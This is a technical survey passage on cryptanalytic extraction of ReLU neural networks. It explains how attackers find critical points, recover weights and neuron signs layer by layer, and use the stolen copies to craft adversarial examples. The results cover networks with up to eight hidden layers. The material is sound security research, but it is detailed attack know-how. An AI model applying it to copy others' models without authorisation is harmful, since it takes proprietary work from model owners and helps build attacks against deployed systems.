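The attack does not work unchanged on deeper networks, because their creases come from several layers and the attacker controls the inputs of later layers only indirectly. Liu and colleagues, among others, have since extended it.

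### Finding the critical points

The attack also begins with a line u + t·v through the input space. As t increases, each neuron's input rises or falls steadily, so each neuron has exactly one critical point on the line, unless the line runs parallel to its boundary. A real attack chooses u and v at random. For the example, the line (t, 0, 0) is more convenient. The output along it is

- 0.5 for t ≤ −0.5
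- −0.5 − 2t for −0.5 ≤ t ≤ 1
- t − 3.5 for t ≥ 1

Binary search gains only one bit of precision per step. Jagielski and colleagues use the fact that an interval with a single crease contains just two straight pieces, so the attacker can compute where they meet. Let y₁ and m₁ be the output and slope at the left end t₁, and y₂ and m₂ those at the right end t₂. The two lines then meet at

t* = t₁ + (y₂ − y₁ − (t₂ − t₁)·m₂) / (m₁ − m₂)

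On the interval from 0 to 2, two queries close together at the left end give an output of −0.5 and a slope of −2. Two more at the right end give −1.5 and a slope of 1. The formula gives t* = (−1.5 + 0.5 − 2) / (−2 − 1) = 1, and both lines have height −2.5 there. A fifth query confirms that f(1, 0, 0) = −2.5. If the output had been different, the interval would have contained more than one crease, and the attacker would have split it and tried again. These five queries locate the crease to more than 20 bits of precision, which would take binary search at least 20 steps.

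The algorithm as printed omits a necessary check that the two lines meet inside the interval. On the interval from −2 to 2, the left line has constant height 0.5 and the right line has height t − 3.5. They meet at t = 4, where the predicted height is 0.5. The true output at (4, 0, 0) is also 0.5, because the right-hand piece continues that far, so the printed test accepts t = 4 even though neither neuron has a critical point there. With the added check, an attacker rejects t = 4 and splits the interval at 0. The right half then gives t = 1 and the left half gives t = −0.5.

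An interval with several creases can still pass this check if they happen to produce the predicted height. Carlini and colleagues call such cases pathological and report that they do not occur in practice.

In the analysis by Milli and colleagues, the search covers t from −h² to h². For 128 neurons, that is −16,384 to 16,384, far outside the range of pixel values, which is one reason the attacker must be free to choose the inputs. The attacker can stop after finding h critical points. But *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026), which uses the same kind of search in a proof, notes that there is no fixed limit on how many queries this takes if nothing is known about how close together the points are. The attacks described in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) still begin by comparing slopes on nearby intervals.

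### From changes in slope to weights

At a critical point x*, the attacker takes a small step c in some direction v and an equal step in the opposite direction, and computes

D(v) = [f(x* + c·v) − 2·f(x*) + f(x* − c·v)] / c

This is the change in slope along v. If c is small enough, no other neuron switches on or off, so all the other neurons contribute only linear terms, which cancel. The neuron at its critical point receives c·(w·v) after one step and −c·(w·v) after the other. It is active after only one of them, so

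D(v) = a·|w·v|

where w is its incoming weights and a its outgoing weight. With c = 0.1 and v = (1, 0, 0), the outputs around (1, 0, 0) are −2.4, −2.5 and −2.3, which gives D = (−2.4 + 5 − 2.3)/0.1 = 3. The table lists the changes in slope at both critical points, where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the directions of the three axes.

| Direction | At (1, 0, 0) | At (−0.5, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 3 | −2 |
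| e₂ | 6 | −1 |
| e₃ | 6 | −1 |
| e₁ + e₂ | 3 | −3 |
| e₁ + e₃ | 9 | −3 |

At the first critical point, the changes along the axes are 3, 6 and 6, so the weights are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 2, ignoring signs. Along e₁ + e₂ the change is 3, the difference between 6 and 3, so the first two weights have opposite signs. Along e₁ + e₃ it is 9, the sum of 3 and 6, so the first and third weights have the same sign. The weights are therefore (1, −2, 2) up to a common factor. The neuron's input is zero at (1, 0, 0), so with these weights its bias must be −1. Reversing the signs of all three weights and the bias would fit equally well.

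At the second critical point, the changes are in the ratio 1 : 0.5 : 0.5, and the change along each of the two summed directions equals the sum of the separate changes, so the weights all have the same sign. The second neuron therefore has weights (1, 0.5, 0.5) and bias 0.5, again up to a common sign. The true values are twice as large, but the outgoing weight can compensate.

Dividing by the first weight works badly if that weight is close to zero, because its rounding error then affects all the other weights. Carlini and colleagues therefore divide by the weight that gives the smallest estimated error.

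The attacker could also estimate the whole gradient at one point on each side of the crease. Subtracting the two would give the relative signs immediately, as in Milli and colleagues' method. Carlini and colleagues explain that this is less accurate in practice because the attacker would have to step away from the crease and then measure each slope with much smaller steps to avoid crossing back over it. With 64-bit numbers, an output near 1 has a rounding error of roughly 10⁻¹⁶. Dividing this by a step of 10⁻³ gives a slope error of about 10⁻¹³, but dividing it by a step of 10⁻⁶ gives about 10⁻¹⁰.

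### The side on which each neuron is active

The changes in slope at the second critical point are negative, so the second neuron's outgoing weight must be negative. The attacker cannot tell from these changes on which side the neuron is active (the neuron sign), because reversing the neuron sign changes the output only by a linear term. To find it, the attacker needs to compare outputs further away.

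Jagielski and colleagues look for an input z at which every hidden neuron receives zero, and then move so that only one neuron's input changes. In the example, z has to satisfy

z₁ − 2z₂ + 2z₃ − 1 = 0

z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 0.5z₃ + 0.5 = 0

One solution is z = (−0.2, −0.6, 0). Adding v₁ = (0.2, −0.4, 0) raises the first neuron's input by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged. Adding v₂ = (0.8, 0.4, 0) raises the second neuron's input by 1 and leaves the first's unchanged. Such points and directions always exist when the weight vectors are linearly independent. The table shows each neuron's input, computed from the recovered weights, and the victim's output.

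| Query | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| z + v₁ | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |
| z − v₁ | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| z + v₂ | 0 | 1 | −1.5 |
| z − v₂ | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |

For both neurons, the output changes only when the computed input is positive, so both signs are right. If the attacker had started with (−1, 2, −2) and a bias of 1 for the first neuron, the output would have changed only when the computed input was negative, and the attacker would have reversed the signs of all four numbers.

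The paper's text leaves the biases out of the condition for z, which is only that the weights times z equal zero. In the example, z = (0, 0, 0) meets this condition, but the first neuron receives −1 there. Moving by v₁ in either direction changes this to 0 or −2, and the output is −0.5 in all three cases, so the test fails.

Carlini and colleagues start from each neuron's own critical point, so they don't need a common zero. At (1, 0, 0), the output is −2.5. Adding v₁ to this point changes the output to 0.5, while subtracting v₁ leaves it at −2.5. Since neither step changes the second neuron's input, these outputs determine the first neuron's sign.

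### The output layer

Once the attacker knows the hidden layer, only the outgoing weights and the output bias are missing:

f(x) = α₁·max(0, x₁ − 2x₂ + 2x₃ − 1) + α₂·max(0, x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 0.5) + β

The unknowns α₁, α₂ and β appear only linearly, so the attacker can find them by least squares from earlier queries. At (−0.5, 0, 0) both neurons output zero, so β = 0.5. At (1, 0, 0) the equation is 1.5α₂ + 0.5 = −2.5, which gives α₂ = −2. At (2, 0, 0), an endpoint of the search, it is α₁ + 2.5·(−2) + 0.5 = −1.5, which gives α₁ = 3. The finished copy is

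f̂(x) = 3·max(0, x₁ − 2x₂ + 2x₃ − 1) − 2·max(0, x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 0.5) + 0.5

It has different weights from the victim but gives the same output on every input.

### How many queries the attack needs

The search for critical points takes O(h·log h) queries. Measuring the changes in slope takes a fixed number of queries for each of the d inputs of each neuron, or O(dh) in total. Finding the signs takes three queries per neuron, and computing the output layer can reuse earlier queries. Since h is smaller than d, so is log h, and the total is O(h·log h + dh + h) = O(dh).

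The version with ordinary queries that Milli and colleagues describe needs more queries by a factor of log h, because it estimates a complete gradient at every step of the search. Jagielski and colleagues measure only the slope along the line at each step, which takes two queries regardless of the number of inputs.

No method can use far fewer queries without additional information. The hidden layer has dh incoming weights, and each query to a network with a single output returns one number, so the attacker needs on the order of dh queries to determine them all. A ten-class network returns ten numbers per query, which lowers this bound by a factor of ten, but the bound is still proportional to dh.

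### Results on trained networks

Jagielski and colleagues trained networks with 16 to 512 hidden neurons on MNIST and CIFAR-10, five of each size, and attacked each one. The table shows the average fidelity on the 10,000 MNIST test images. The last column is for a version of the attack that repairs errors by training. The neuron counts follow from the parameter counts, since each neuron has 784 incoming weights.

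| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Queries | Direct attack | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 16 | 2^17.2 (151,000) | 100% | not reported |
| 25,000 | 32 | 2^18.2 (301,000) | 100% | not reported |
| 50,000 | 64 | 2^19.2 (602,000) | 100% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 128 | 2^20.2 (1.2 million) | 99.98% | 100% |
| 200,000 | 256 | 2^21.2 (2.4 million) | not reported | 99.95% |
| 400,000 | 512 | 2^22.2 (4.8 million) | not reported | 99.31% |

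The attack used about 12 queries per incoming weight at every network size, as the O(dh) formula predicts. In their talk, Jagielski and colleagues reported about half as many queries for the same sizes.

A fidelity of 99.98% means that the copy and the victim disagreed on 2 of the 10,000 images. The MNIST victims were between 94.3% and 98.3% accurate, so two separately trained networks would also have agreed on most images. The CIFAR-10 results are more impressive because a single hidden layer is poorly suited to colour photographs, and the smallest victim classified only 29.2% of them correctly. Copies of networks with fewer than 200,000 parameters still agreed with their victims on 100% of test images, and copies of larger networks agreed on more than 99%. The copy of the smallest victim therefore repeated its mistakes on about 70% of the images.

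The average error in the recovered incoming weights was 0.0000009 for one of the smaller MNIST networks. Lejla Batina and colleagues had earlier recovered the weights of a network of similar size with an average error of 0.0025, by measuring the electromagnetic signals and power use of the processor that ran it. Their method works on deeper networks but requires access to the hardware.

### How one wrong weight spreads

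About 1 in 10,000 slope measurements went wrong, and each error made one recovered weight noticeably inaccurate. A network with 12,500 parameters should therefore have about one inaccurate weight, and a network with 100,000 about ten.

An error in one weight also changes the bias, because the attacker computes the bias from the condition that the neuron receives zero at its critical point x*. Suppose that in the example the attacker finds the first neuron at the critical point (1, 5, 5) and measures its second weight as −1.9 instead of −2. The bias then comes out as −(1 − 9.5 + 10) = −1.5 instead of −1. Even on inputs with x₂ = 0, where the wrong weight has no effect, the neuron now receives 0.5 too little. In general, an error of δ in weight j changes what the neuron receives by δ·(xⱼ − x*ⱼ). This change can be large, because the search line extends far beyond ordinary inputs and x* may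 lie far from them. The wrong bias also distorts the output weights that the attacker fits by least squares.

Carlini and colleagues measured the effect of these errors on inputs other than the test images. They ran the original attack on a network with 784 inputs, 32 hidden neurons and one output. The largest error in any weight was about 0.3, and the copy's output was off by as much as 9 even after they excluded the worst billionth of the inputs. Most of the inputs they considered look nothing like digits. So 100% fidelity on test images did not mean that the copies were functionally equivalent.

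Their own version corrects the first estimate of the weights. It uses the recovered neuron to compute many points at which the neuron should receive zero, searches near each one for the victim's actual crease, and fits the weights to these more accurate points. Since the search sometimes finds another neuron's crease, it fits them with a method that is less sensitive to outliers than least squares. For the same type of network, this reduced the largest weight error to about 8·10⁻¹⁰ with twice as many queries. With 128 hidden neurons, the attack used about 3 million queries, and the copy's output was within 4·10⁻⁸ of the victim's on every input they considered.

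### Repairing the copy by training

Jagielski and colleagues' own remedy combines direct computation with learning. They keep the recovered weights Â and biases b̂ of the hidden layer fixed, and use gradient descent to find a correction W₀ to the biases, new output weights W₁ and a new output bias W₂. In a slightly simplified notation, they minimise the average over training inputs x of

‖O(x) − W₁·max(0, Âx + b̂ + W₀) − W₂‖

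where O is the victim. For 128 hidden neurons and ten classes, this leaves 128 + 1,280 + 10 = 1,418 numbers to learn, about 1.4% of the network. For any given W₀, finding the rest is a linear problem, so the training is far easier than training a whole student. In the ResNet-20 experiment, too, imitation worked once the student started close enough to the teacher.

With this repair, fidelity was still 99.31% at 400,000 parameters. The training compensates for the bad weights' effects on inputs that resemble the training data but does not correct the weights, so the copy may remain inaccurate on other inputs.

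One of the reported improvements is hard to reconcile with the table. According to the text, the worst copy of a 128-neuron network had 80% fidelity before the repair and 99.75% after it. If one of five copies had 80% fidelity, the average could not exceed 96%, but the average in the table is 99.98%. Either the 80% comes from a run that is not in the table, or one of the figures is wrong.

Jagielski and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could use the repaired copies to fool the victim. They created adversarial examples on each copy in 20 steps, changing no pixel by more than 0.1 on MNIST or 0.03 on CIFAR-10. Every example also fooled the victim, even for the networks with 400,000 parameters, so this use does not require a perfect copy. But adversarial examples often fool separately trained networks too, and the paper gives no baseline for this.

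### Why the limits on imitation do not apply

The lower bound that Das and colleagues proved for deep random networks covers only statistical-query methods, which learn from averages with limited precision. It does not cover the direct attack, which compares individual outputs at points chosen to lie just on either side of a crease. Only about one in a million random inputs lies within 10⁻⁶ of a typical crease, so the outputs there have almost no effect on an average, and a tolerance of 0.01 would hide that effect completely. An attacker who can choose the inputs needs only three queries to measure the change in slope at the crease. However, the attacker must first find the creases, so not every network is easy to copy.

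Training randomness does not limit the attack either, because the attacker measures the victim's finished weights directly. Carlini and colleagues note that their results hold whether the network's function came from stochastic gradient descent or another method.

The attack makes random choices, but these have little effect on the result. A different search line crosses the same boundaries at different points and in a different order, but leads to the same neurons. Occasional measurement errors can differ between runs, so an attacker could detect bad weights by running the attack twice and comparing the results. The repair step involves training, but it learns so few numbers that copies made with different seeds can differ only slightly.

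## Attacks on networks with more hidden layers

In 2020 Carlini and colleagues extended the attack on networks with one hidden layer to networks with two and three. They describe three obstacles. First, the attacker does not know which layer a critical point belongs to. Second, the attacker controls the inputs of deeper neurons only indirectly, because those inputs are the outputs of earlier layers. Third, small errors in one recovered layer grow in the next. The neuron signs also become harder to find.

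Suppose a network has two inputs, and the neurons of its first hidden layer compute max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂). One neuron in the second layer receives

max(0, x₁) + 2·max(0, x₂) − 2

The boundary of this neuron, where it receives exactly zero, has three straight pieces:

- x₁ = 2, where x₂ is negative
- x₁ + 2x₂ = 2, where both inputs are positive
- x₂ = 1, where x₁ is negative

The boundary bends at (2, 0) and (0, 1), where it meets the first-layer boundaries. An attacker who finds the critical point (2, −3) sees a crease that looks identical to one from a first-layer neuron with weights (1, 0) and a bias of −2. The attacker also cannot give the second-layer neuron arbitrary inputs, because the first layer never outputs a negative number.

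Errors also grow from layer to layer, which is just as serious a problem. Carlini and colleagues found that rounding limits the precision of the first layer's weights to about 10⁻⁶. This error grows to about 10⁻⁴ in the second layer, which can make recovery of the third layer fail completely. They therefore refine each layer before moving on to the next, using the same correction as for one hidden layer. This reduces the relative error of the weights from about 3·10⁻⁵ to 3·10⁻¹¹ or less.

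### Recovering one layer at a time

The approach comes from the analysis of block ciphers, which encrypt data in a series of similar rounds. Each round combines a linear step with a small nonlinear one, much like a layer of a neural network. Analysts try to undo the rounds one by one.

The attacker first collects critical points from all layers along random lines, then treats each point as if it belonged to a first-layer neuron and computes that neuron's weights from changes in slope. Two critical points of the same first-layer neuron give the same weights up to a common factor. For a deeper neuron, the result depends on which earlier neurons are active. In the example, (2, −3), (1, 0.5) and (−3, 1) are critical points of the same second-layer neuron, but they give the weights (1, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 1). The attacker therefore keeps only the weights that turn up repeatedly.

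Once the attacker knows the first layer, including its signs, they can compute its outputs for any input, and the second layer becomes the new target. Carlini and colleagues call this peeling off a layer. The attacker can no longer change one input of the target layer at a time, but can take a small step in a random direction v and compute the resulting change u in the previous layer's outputs. At a critical point of a neuron with incoming weights w, the change in slope is then

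D(v) = c·|w·u|

where c is an unknown constant that is the same for every direction. Each direction gives one equation for w. With enough directions, the attacker can solve for the weights up to a common factor.

This gives the attacker only a partial signature, because on average about half of the neurons in the previous layer are inactive at any given point. A small step does not change their outputs, so the corresponding entries of u are zero and the equations contain no information about the weights that multiply those outputs.

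### Merging partial signatures

Different critical points of the same neuron have different gaps, so the attacker can combine them. Suppose a neuron has the incoming weights (2, −1, 3, 4). At one critical point the last neuron of the previous layer is inactive, and at another the first one is. The two partial signatures, each with its own unknown factor, might be

(4, −2, 6, ?)

(?, 1, −3, −4)

The two signatures overlap in the second and third positions, and the ratio between them is −2 in both. This suggests that they belong to the same neuron. Multiplying the second signature by −2 gives (?, −2, 6, 8), and combining this with the first gives (4, −2, 6, 8), which is twice the true weights. If the second signature had been (?, 1, 2, −4), the ratios would have been −2 and 3, and the attacker would have concluded that the signatures belong to different neurons. A single shared position would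 not be enough to tell, because there would be no second ratio to compare.

Some weights may still be missing after the attacker has merged all the random critical points. To find them, the attacker follows the neuron's boundary from a known critical point until it meets the boundary of an earlier neuron and bends. The attacker then searches the edge of a small square around the bend to find where the neuron's boundary continues. The edge crosses each neuron's boundary twice, and the attacker enlarges the square until a fifth crossing appears. On the far side of the bend, the earlier neuron has switched on or off, which may reveal the missing weight.

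### Searching for the signs

With one hidden layer, a wrong sign causes only a linear error, which a linear term at the end can correct. In a deeper network, this correction isn't possible because the next layer receives only the ReLU outputs, so the attacker has to get every sign right before moving to the next layer.

If the layers become narrower towards the output, the attacker can sometimes change one neuron's input without changing the inputs to the others in its layer, as in the attack on one hidden layer. But this requires a network input that produces the desired values in every earlier layer, and often none exists because some of those values would be negative, which a ReLU cannot output.

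In the general method of Carlini and colleagues, the attacker tries every combination of signs. The attacker first collects many critical points of a single neuron in the next layer, then computes what the target layer would output at these points for each combination. Some weighted sum of the outputs, plus a bias, is zero at every point if the signs are right, but such a sum almost never exists if they are wrong.

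Trying every combination takes few queries because the same critical points work for all of them, but a layer of d neurons has 2^d combinations, which is about a million for 20 neurons and about 10^77 for 256. Hanna Foerster and colleagues later tested the search in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*. It took a little over three minutes for a layer of 20 neurons, and they estimated that it would take about 36 hours for 25 neurons and about two months for 30.

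### Results from 2020

The table shows Carlini and colleagues' results. An architecture of 10-20-20-1 means ten inputs, two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, and one output. The last column gives an upper bound on the difference between the outputs of the copy and the victim.

| Architecture | Hidden layers | Queries | Largest output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-10-10-1 | 2 | 66,000 | 4·10⁻¹² |
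| 10-20-20-1 | 2 | 140,000 | 2·10⁻¹² |
| 80-40-20-1 | 2 | 371,000 | 7·10⁻¹³ |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 3 | 228,000 | 9·10⁻⁸ |

David Rolnick and Konrad Kording developed a related method at about the same time, in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*. It also relies on first-layer boundaries being straight while later ones bend. According to Carlini and colleagues, its theory covers deep networks, but the implementation recovered only the first two layers. On the 10-10-10-1 network, it used about 4 million queries and left an output error of up to 0.09. On the 10-20-20-1 network, it failed in all ten attempts.

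These copies are extremely precise, but the networks are very small. The largest has 4,020 weights, compared with about 100,000 in the largest one-hidden-layer network attacked in the same paper. As Foerster and colleagues point out, the networks had also been trained on random data instead of a real task, which made them easier to copy.

### Finding signs in polynomial time

The exhaustive search seemed to be the main barrier to attacking larger networks. In 2024 Isaac Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced the search with two methods whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Liu and colleagues describe both methods.

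One method sets up a system of equations. Around some input x, the attacker takes many tiny steps. Each step changes the victim's output by

c₁·(w₁·u) + c₂·(w₂·u) + … , with one term for each neuron in the target layer

Here wₖ holds the recovered weights of neuron k, and cₖ measures how strongly the neuron affects the output. If the neuron is inactive at x, cₖ is zero. The attacker can compute every wₖ·u, so only the cₖ are unknown.

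Suppose one step changes the first neuron's input by 1, leaves the second neuron's input unchanged, and changes the output by 3. Another step changes both inputs by 1 and also changes the output by 3. Then c₁ is 3 and c₂ is 0, so the second neuron must be inactive at x. If its recovered weights and bias give it a positive input there, its recovered sign is wrong.

To solve the equations, the attacker must be able to change the neurons' inputs in as many independent ways as there are neurons in the layer. This is usually possible only in the first layer.

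The other method, called the neuron wiggle, tests one neuron at a time. From one of the neuron's critical points, the attacker takes a tiny step in the direction that changes the neuron's input the most, and then an equal step from the same point in the opposite direction. The neuron is active on only one side, so the output should change more on that side.

Other active neurons can make this test fail. Suppose the tested neuron adds 5 to the output on its active side, while the others add 2 on that side and subtract 2 on the other. The total changes are 7 and −2, so the test correctly picks the side with the larger change. But if the others subtract 8 on the active side and add 8 on the other, the changes are −3 and 8, and the test picks the wrong side. The attacker therefore repeats the test at many critical points and takes a majority vote. The confidence in the result is the share of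 tests that agree with the majority.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights. They found the signs of all but ten of its 2,048 hidden neurons in 30 minutes on a 256-core computer. But they skipped the earlier stage of the attack and assumed that the attacker already had every signature, so their result does not show that anyone could copy an eight-layer network from queries.

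### Stuck at the fourth hidden layer

Foerster and colleagues combined the two stages in a single program and found that recovering the signatures took nearly all the time. For the layer of 25 neurons, the neuron wiggle recovered the signs in five seconds instead of an estimated 36 hours. The improved attack copied a network with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters, trained on MNIST, in 98 minutes.

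The attack did not get far into deeper networks. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons, it took about eight minutes to recover the signatures of the second layer. In the fourth layer, it had found only 6 of the 16 neurons after 36 hours, and in the eighth it had found none. It fell short even though, according to Liu and colleagues, these tests supplied the true weights of all earlier layers.

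The neuron wiggle was also less reliable than its inventors, Canales-Martínez and colleagues, had hoped. They expected that testing more critical points would correct any wrong signs, but in the tests reported in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, the confidence in the signs stopped changing after about ten points. Correct signs typically had a confidence above 0.75, and wrong ones averaged 0.64. The neurons whose signs are hard to recover have weights close to those of other neurons in the same layer, so almost any step that affects one affects the others too.

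A few wrong signs can make a copy much less accurate. In a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, flipping one difficult sign in the second layer reduced the accuracy, measured against the original network, to 94.5%. Five flipped signs reduced it to between 55% and 68%, and 28 reduced it to 27%. During an attack, a single wrong sign also makes the next layer's signatures fail. Foerster and colleagues use this failure to check uncertain signs. They start recovering the next layer in parallel for every combination of these signs and stop each attempt that produces errors. They never found more than ten uncertain or wrong signs, so there were at most 1,024 attempts, but the number doubles with each additional uncertain neuron.

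Networks trained on MNIST were harder to copy than networks trained on random data, because many of their neurons are rarely active and the attacker struggles to find inputs that activate them. The time needed also varied widely with random choices. Recovering the second layer took 8 minutes for one network and 77 minutes for another that differed only in its training seed.

The attack's own random seed also affects its speed and accuracy. On a network with three hidden layers, runs with three different seeds each took more than 1,000 seconds to recover the second layer and got between 4 and 10 of its 16 neurons wrong. A run with a fourth seed took 54 seconds and got all 16 right. Randomness can therefore make an analytic attack slow or unreliable, but an attacker can run it again with another seed.

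### When the equations have too many solutions

Liu and colleagues found that the signatures fail in deeper layers partly because the equations for a neuron's weights often have infinitely many solutions. This happens when an earlier layer has fewer active neurons than the layer just before the target.

To see how, call the outputs of three first-layer neurons r₁, r₂ and r₃. Three second-layer neurons, all active, output r₁, r₂ + r₃ and r₁ + r₂ − r₃. The target is a third-layer neuron with weights (1, 2, 3), so apart from its bias it receives

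1·r₁ + 2·(r₂ + r₃) + 3·(r₁ + r₂ − r₃) = 4r₁ + 5r₂ − r₃

At a critical point where r₃ is inactive, the attacker can measure only the coefficients of r₁ and r₂. For unknown weights (a, b, c), this gives the equations a + c = 4 and b + c = 5. The true weights satisfy them, but so do (4, 5, 0) and (0, 1, 4). The original attack picks one solution, which is almost certainly wrong, and then cannot merge it with the results from other critical points.

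The problem gets worse with depth because there are more earlier layers in which too few neurons may be active. Let P be the probability that a given layer has enough active neurons. If this is independent from layer to layer, the probability of failure at layer i is

1 − P^(i−1)

If P were 0.8, for example, 49% of critical points would fail at layer 4 and 79% at layer 8. The failure rate can be much higher in real networks. In an MNIST network with eight neurons per layer, Liu and colleagues found that the original attack could solve the equations at only about 6% of the critical points in layer 4. By the formula, that implies a P of about 0.4, so only about one critical point in 700 would be usable at layer 8.

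To fix this, they keep the whole set of solutions and compare it with the set from another critical point of the same neuron. Suppose r₂ is inactive at the second point and r₃ is active. The attacker then measures the coefficients of r₁ and r₃, which gives a + c = 4 and b − c = −1. Together with the earlier equations, these leave only the true weights (1, 2, 3). In practice, each point has its own unknown scale, which the attacker must also solve for.

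Two critical points of different neurons could also have a common solution by chance. The attack therefore combines two points only if there are more equations than unknowns, which makes a solution very unlikely unless the points belong to the same neuron. The small example would fail this test, and a real attack would need more shared neurons. With this change, the attack could use at least 90% of the target layer's critical points in the same MNIST network.

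### False neurons from deeper layers

Carlini and colleagues had assumed that critical points from deeper layers almost never give matching weights by accident, so they accepted any group of more than two matching points as a neuron in the target layer. But in the example at the start of this section, the points (2, −3) and (2, −5) both lie on the piece of the second-layer boundary where x₁ = 2. Both give the weights (1, 0), so enough such points would look like a first-layer neuron that does not exist.

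In general, critical points of a deeper neuron match whenever the same neurons are active in every layer between the target and that neuron. This happens often in narrow networks, and Liu and colleagues found that the largest groups of matching points could include many false neurons.

To remove critical points that come from deeper layers, the attacker extends each point's supposed boundary to about 100 places where it should cross the boundaries of neurons in the layers already recovered, and checks whether the victim's output still has a crease at each place. If a crease is missing, the boundary has bent at a neuron that the attacker does not yet know, so the critical point must come from a deeper layer. Carlini and colleagues had used a similar test, but only to follow boundaries.

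Some false points pass this test, so the attack also discards suspicious groups. It removes any group less than a tenth the size of the largest, and any group that matches too many points already known to belong to deeper layers. If a group is missing at least half of its weights, the attack removes it for matching even one such point. These limits are rules of thumb chosen for these networks, and another network might need different ones.

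False neurons are much less of a problem in wide networks, where two points rarely have the same active neurons in the layers between. Liu and colleagues tested the fourth layer of a network with sixteen hidden layers of 256 neurons. Among 100,000 critical points, they found 189 groups of more than two points, and only three were false. The false groups had at most four points each, whereas most of the real groups had at least 20.

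### Better precision and more reliable signs

Some of the errors came from the arbitrary scale of the recovered neurons. In the second layer of one MNIST network, the scaling factors ranged from 0.56 to 162. This mix of large and small numbers magnifies rounding errors when the attacker solves the equations for the next layer. Liu and colleagues rescale the columns of the equations to a similar size before solving, then undo the rescaling. In the third layer, this made the partial weights about ten times more precise and raised the share of critical points that merged from 88.9% to 96.2%.

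They also avoid critical points where the slope changes only slightly. The two lines that meet there are almost parallel, so a tiny error in either slope moves the computed intersection a long way.

For the signs, they combine the two methods of Canales-Martínez and colleagues. The neuron wiggle determines the signs of some neurons with high confidence, and at a suitable input many of these neurons are inactive. They have no effect on the output there, so the attacker can remove them from the system of equations. The remaining equations may then be enough to find all the other signs. The attacker can get more equations from nearby linear regions where different neurons are active in the earlier layers but the same ones are active in the target layer and all later layers. In some layers, these extra equations made the neuron wiggle unnecessary.

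On the MNIST network with eight neurons per layer, the neuron wiggle alone found every sign only in layers 6 and 7, while the combined method did so in layers 2 through 8. On the larger CIFAR-10 network that Canales-Martínez and colleagues used, the wiggle alone made 15 mistakes and the combined method made none. Both comparisons assumed that the attacker knew all earlier layers exactly.

### End-to-end results with eight hidden layers

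Liu and colleagues used all these repairs in an end-to-end attack, where every layer has to be recovered from queries and errors can accumulate. The attacker had the same knowledge and access as in the attack on one hidden layer. Two of the victim networks had eight hidden layers of eight neurons each.

| Victim's training data | Effective weights recovered | Coverage | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
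| CIFAR-10 | 99.90% | 73.5% | 933 million | 19.5 hours |
| MNIST | 99.68% | 74.8% | 296 million | 1.8 hours |

A weight is effective if it can affect the output somewhere in the input space under study, which requires both neurons it connects to be active at the same input. Coverage is the share of that space on which no unrecovered weight has an effect. The share of effective weights recovered is much higher than the coverage because most of the weights are in the first layer. In the MNIST network, that layer has 6,272 of the 6,728 weights, and the attack recovered all of them. In the fifth to eighth layers, the attack recovered 85% to 93% of the effective weights. The missing weights, about 20 in total, affect a quarter of the input space.

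The copies were very accurate on about three quarters of the space, with relative output errors of at most 0.04% for the CIFAR-10 network and 0.003% for the MNIST network. These results do not show how faithful the copies are on real images, because Liu and colleagues measured coverage on random inputs from a box that extends 1,000 from the origin in every direction, whereas pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1. The missing weights could matter more or less on photographs or digits than they do in the box.

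The attack also used many queries for such small networks, roughly 40,000 per weight, compared with about 12 in the attack by Jagielski and colleagues on networks with one hidden layer.

The end-to-end attack failed on a third victim, a network trained on MNIST with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons each. It recovered the first three layers completely and about 90% of the effective weights in the fifth and sixth. In the seventh layer, it found the signatures of only 12 of the 16 neurons, with low precision. This was not enough to determine their signs, so the attack could not continue to the eighth layer.

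When Liu and colleagues instead gave the attack the true weights of all earlier layers, it recovered at least 93% of the effective weights in every layer of this network. The abstract's statement that the attack "extracts consistently at least eight layers" therefore holds for the wider network only when the attack is given those weights. Because the attack could recover the seventh layer under these conditions, its failure there in the other experiment came from errors inherited from the six layers before it.

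### Weights that the attack cannot reach

Some missing weights would turn up if the attacker made more queries. Others never appear at any critical point of the neuron they lead to, however many the attacker finds. Liu and colleagues call these unreachable weights. A network with a single input shows how they arise:

f(x) = max(0, max(0, x) + a·max(0, x − 3) − 1)

If a is positive, the second-layer neuron has its only critical point at x = 1. The first-layer neuron max(0, x − 3) is inactive there, so the attack can't measure a there, even though a affects the output beyond x = 3, where both neurons are active. If a were −2, the second-layer neuron would become inactive again at x = 5, and the attack could measure a at this second critical point.

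The table shows how many effective weights the attack missed in each network, with all earlier layers known and 3,000 critical points used for each layer after the first.

| Victim | Unreachable | Reachable with more queries | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 neurons per layer | 5 | 18 | 91.8% |
| MNIST, 8 neurons per layer | 8 | 11 | 74.1% |
| MNIST, 16 neurons per layer | 0 | 25 | 71.4% |

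Doubling the number of critical points raised coverage to 79.5% for the wider MNIST network, but only to 74.8% for the narrower one, because some of its weights were still unreachable. In the end-to-end attack on the narrower network, a single unreachable weight in the seventh layer affected 11% of the input space.

This attack cannot recover unreachable weights, but the victim's outputs may still reveal them. In the example, the output has a slope of 1 + a beyond x = 3, so an attacker who knows everything else can find a by subtracting 1 from the slope. In a larger network, several unknown weights may affect the same region, but an attacker could try to fit them all to the victim's outputs there. Jagielski and colleagues used training in a similar way to repair their copies of one-hidden-layer networks.

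### A comparison with Leaky ReLU

Many of these difficulties arise because an inactive ReLU outputs zero, which hides its input. Leaky ReLU, a common variant, multiplies negative values by a small number α instead. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha et al., 2026) compared the two with α = 0.01. An inactive leaky neuron still passes on a hundredth of its input, so it does not reduce the number of independent ways in which the next layer's inputs can change. But precision may suffer, because a signal that passes through seven inactive neurons shrinks by a factor of 10^14, which brings it close to the rounding error of 64-bit numbers.

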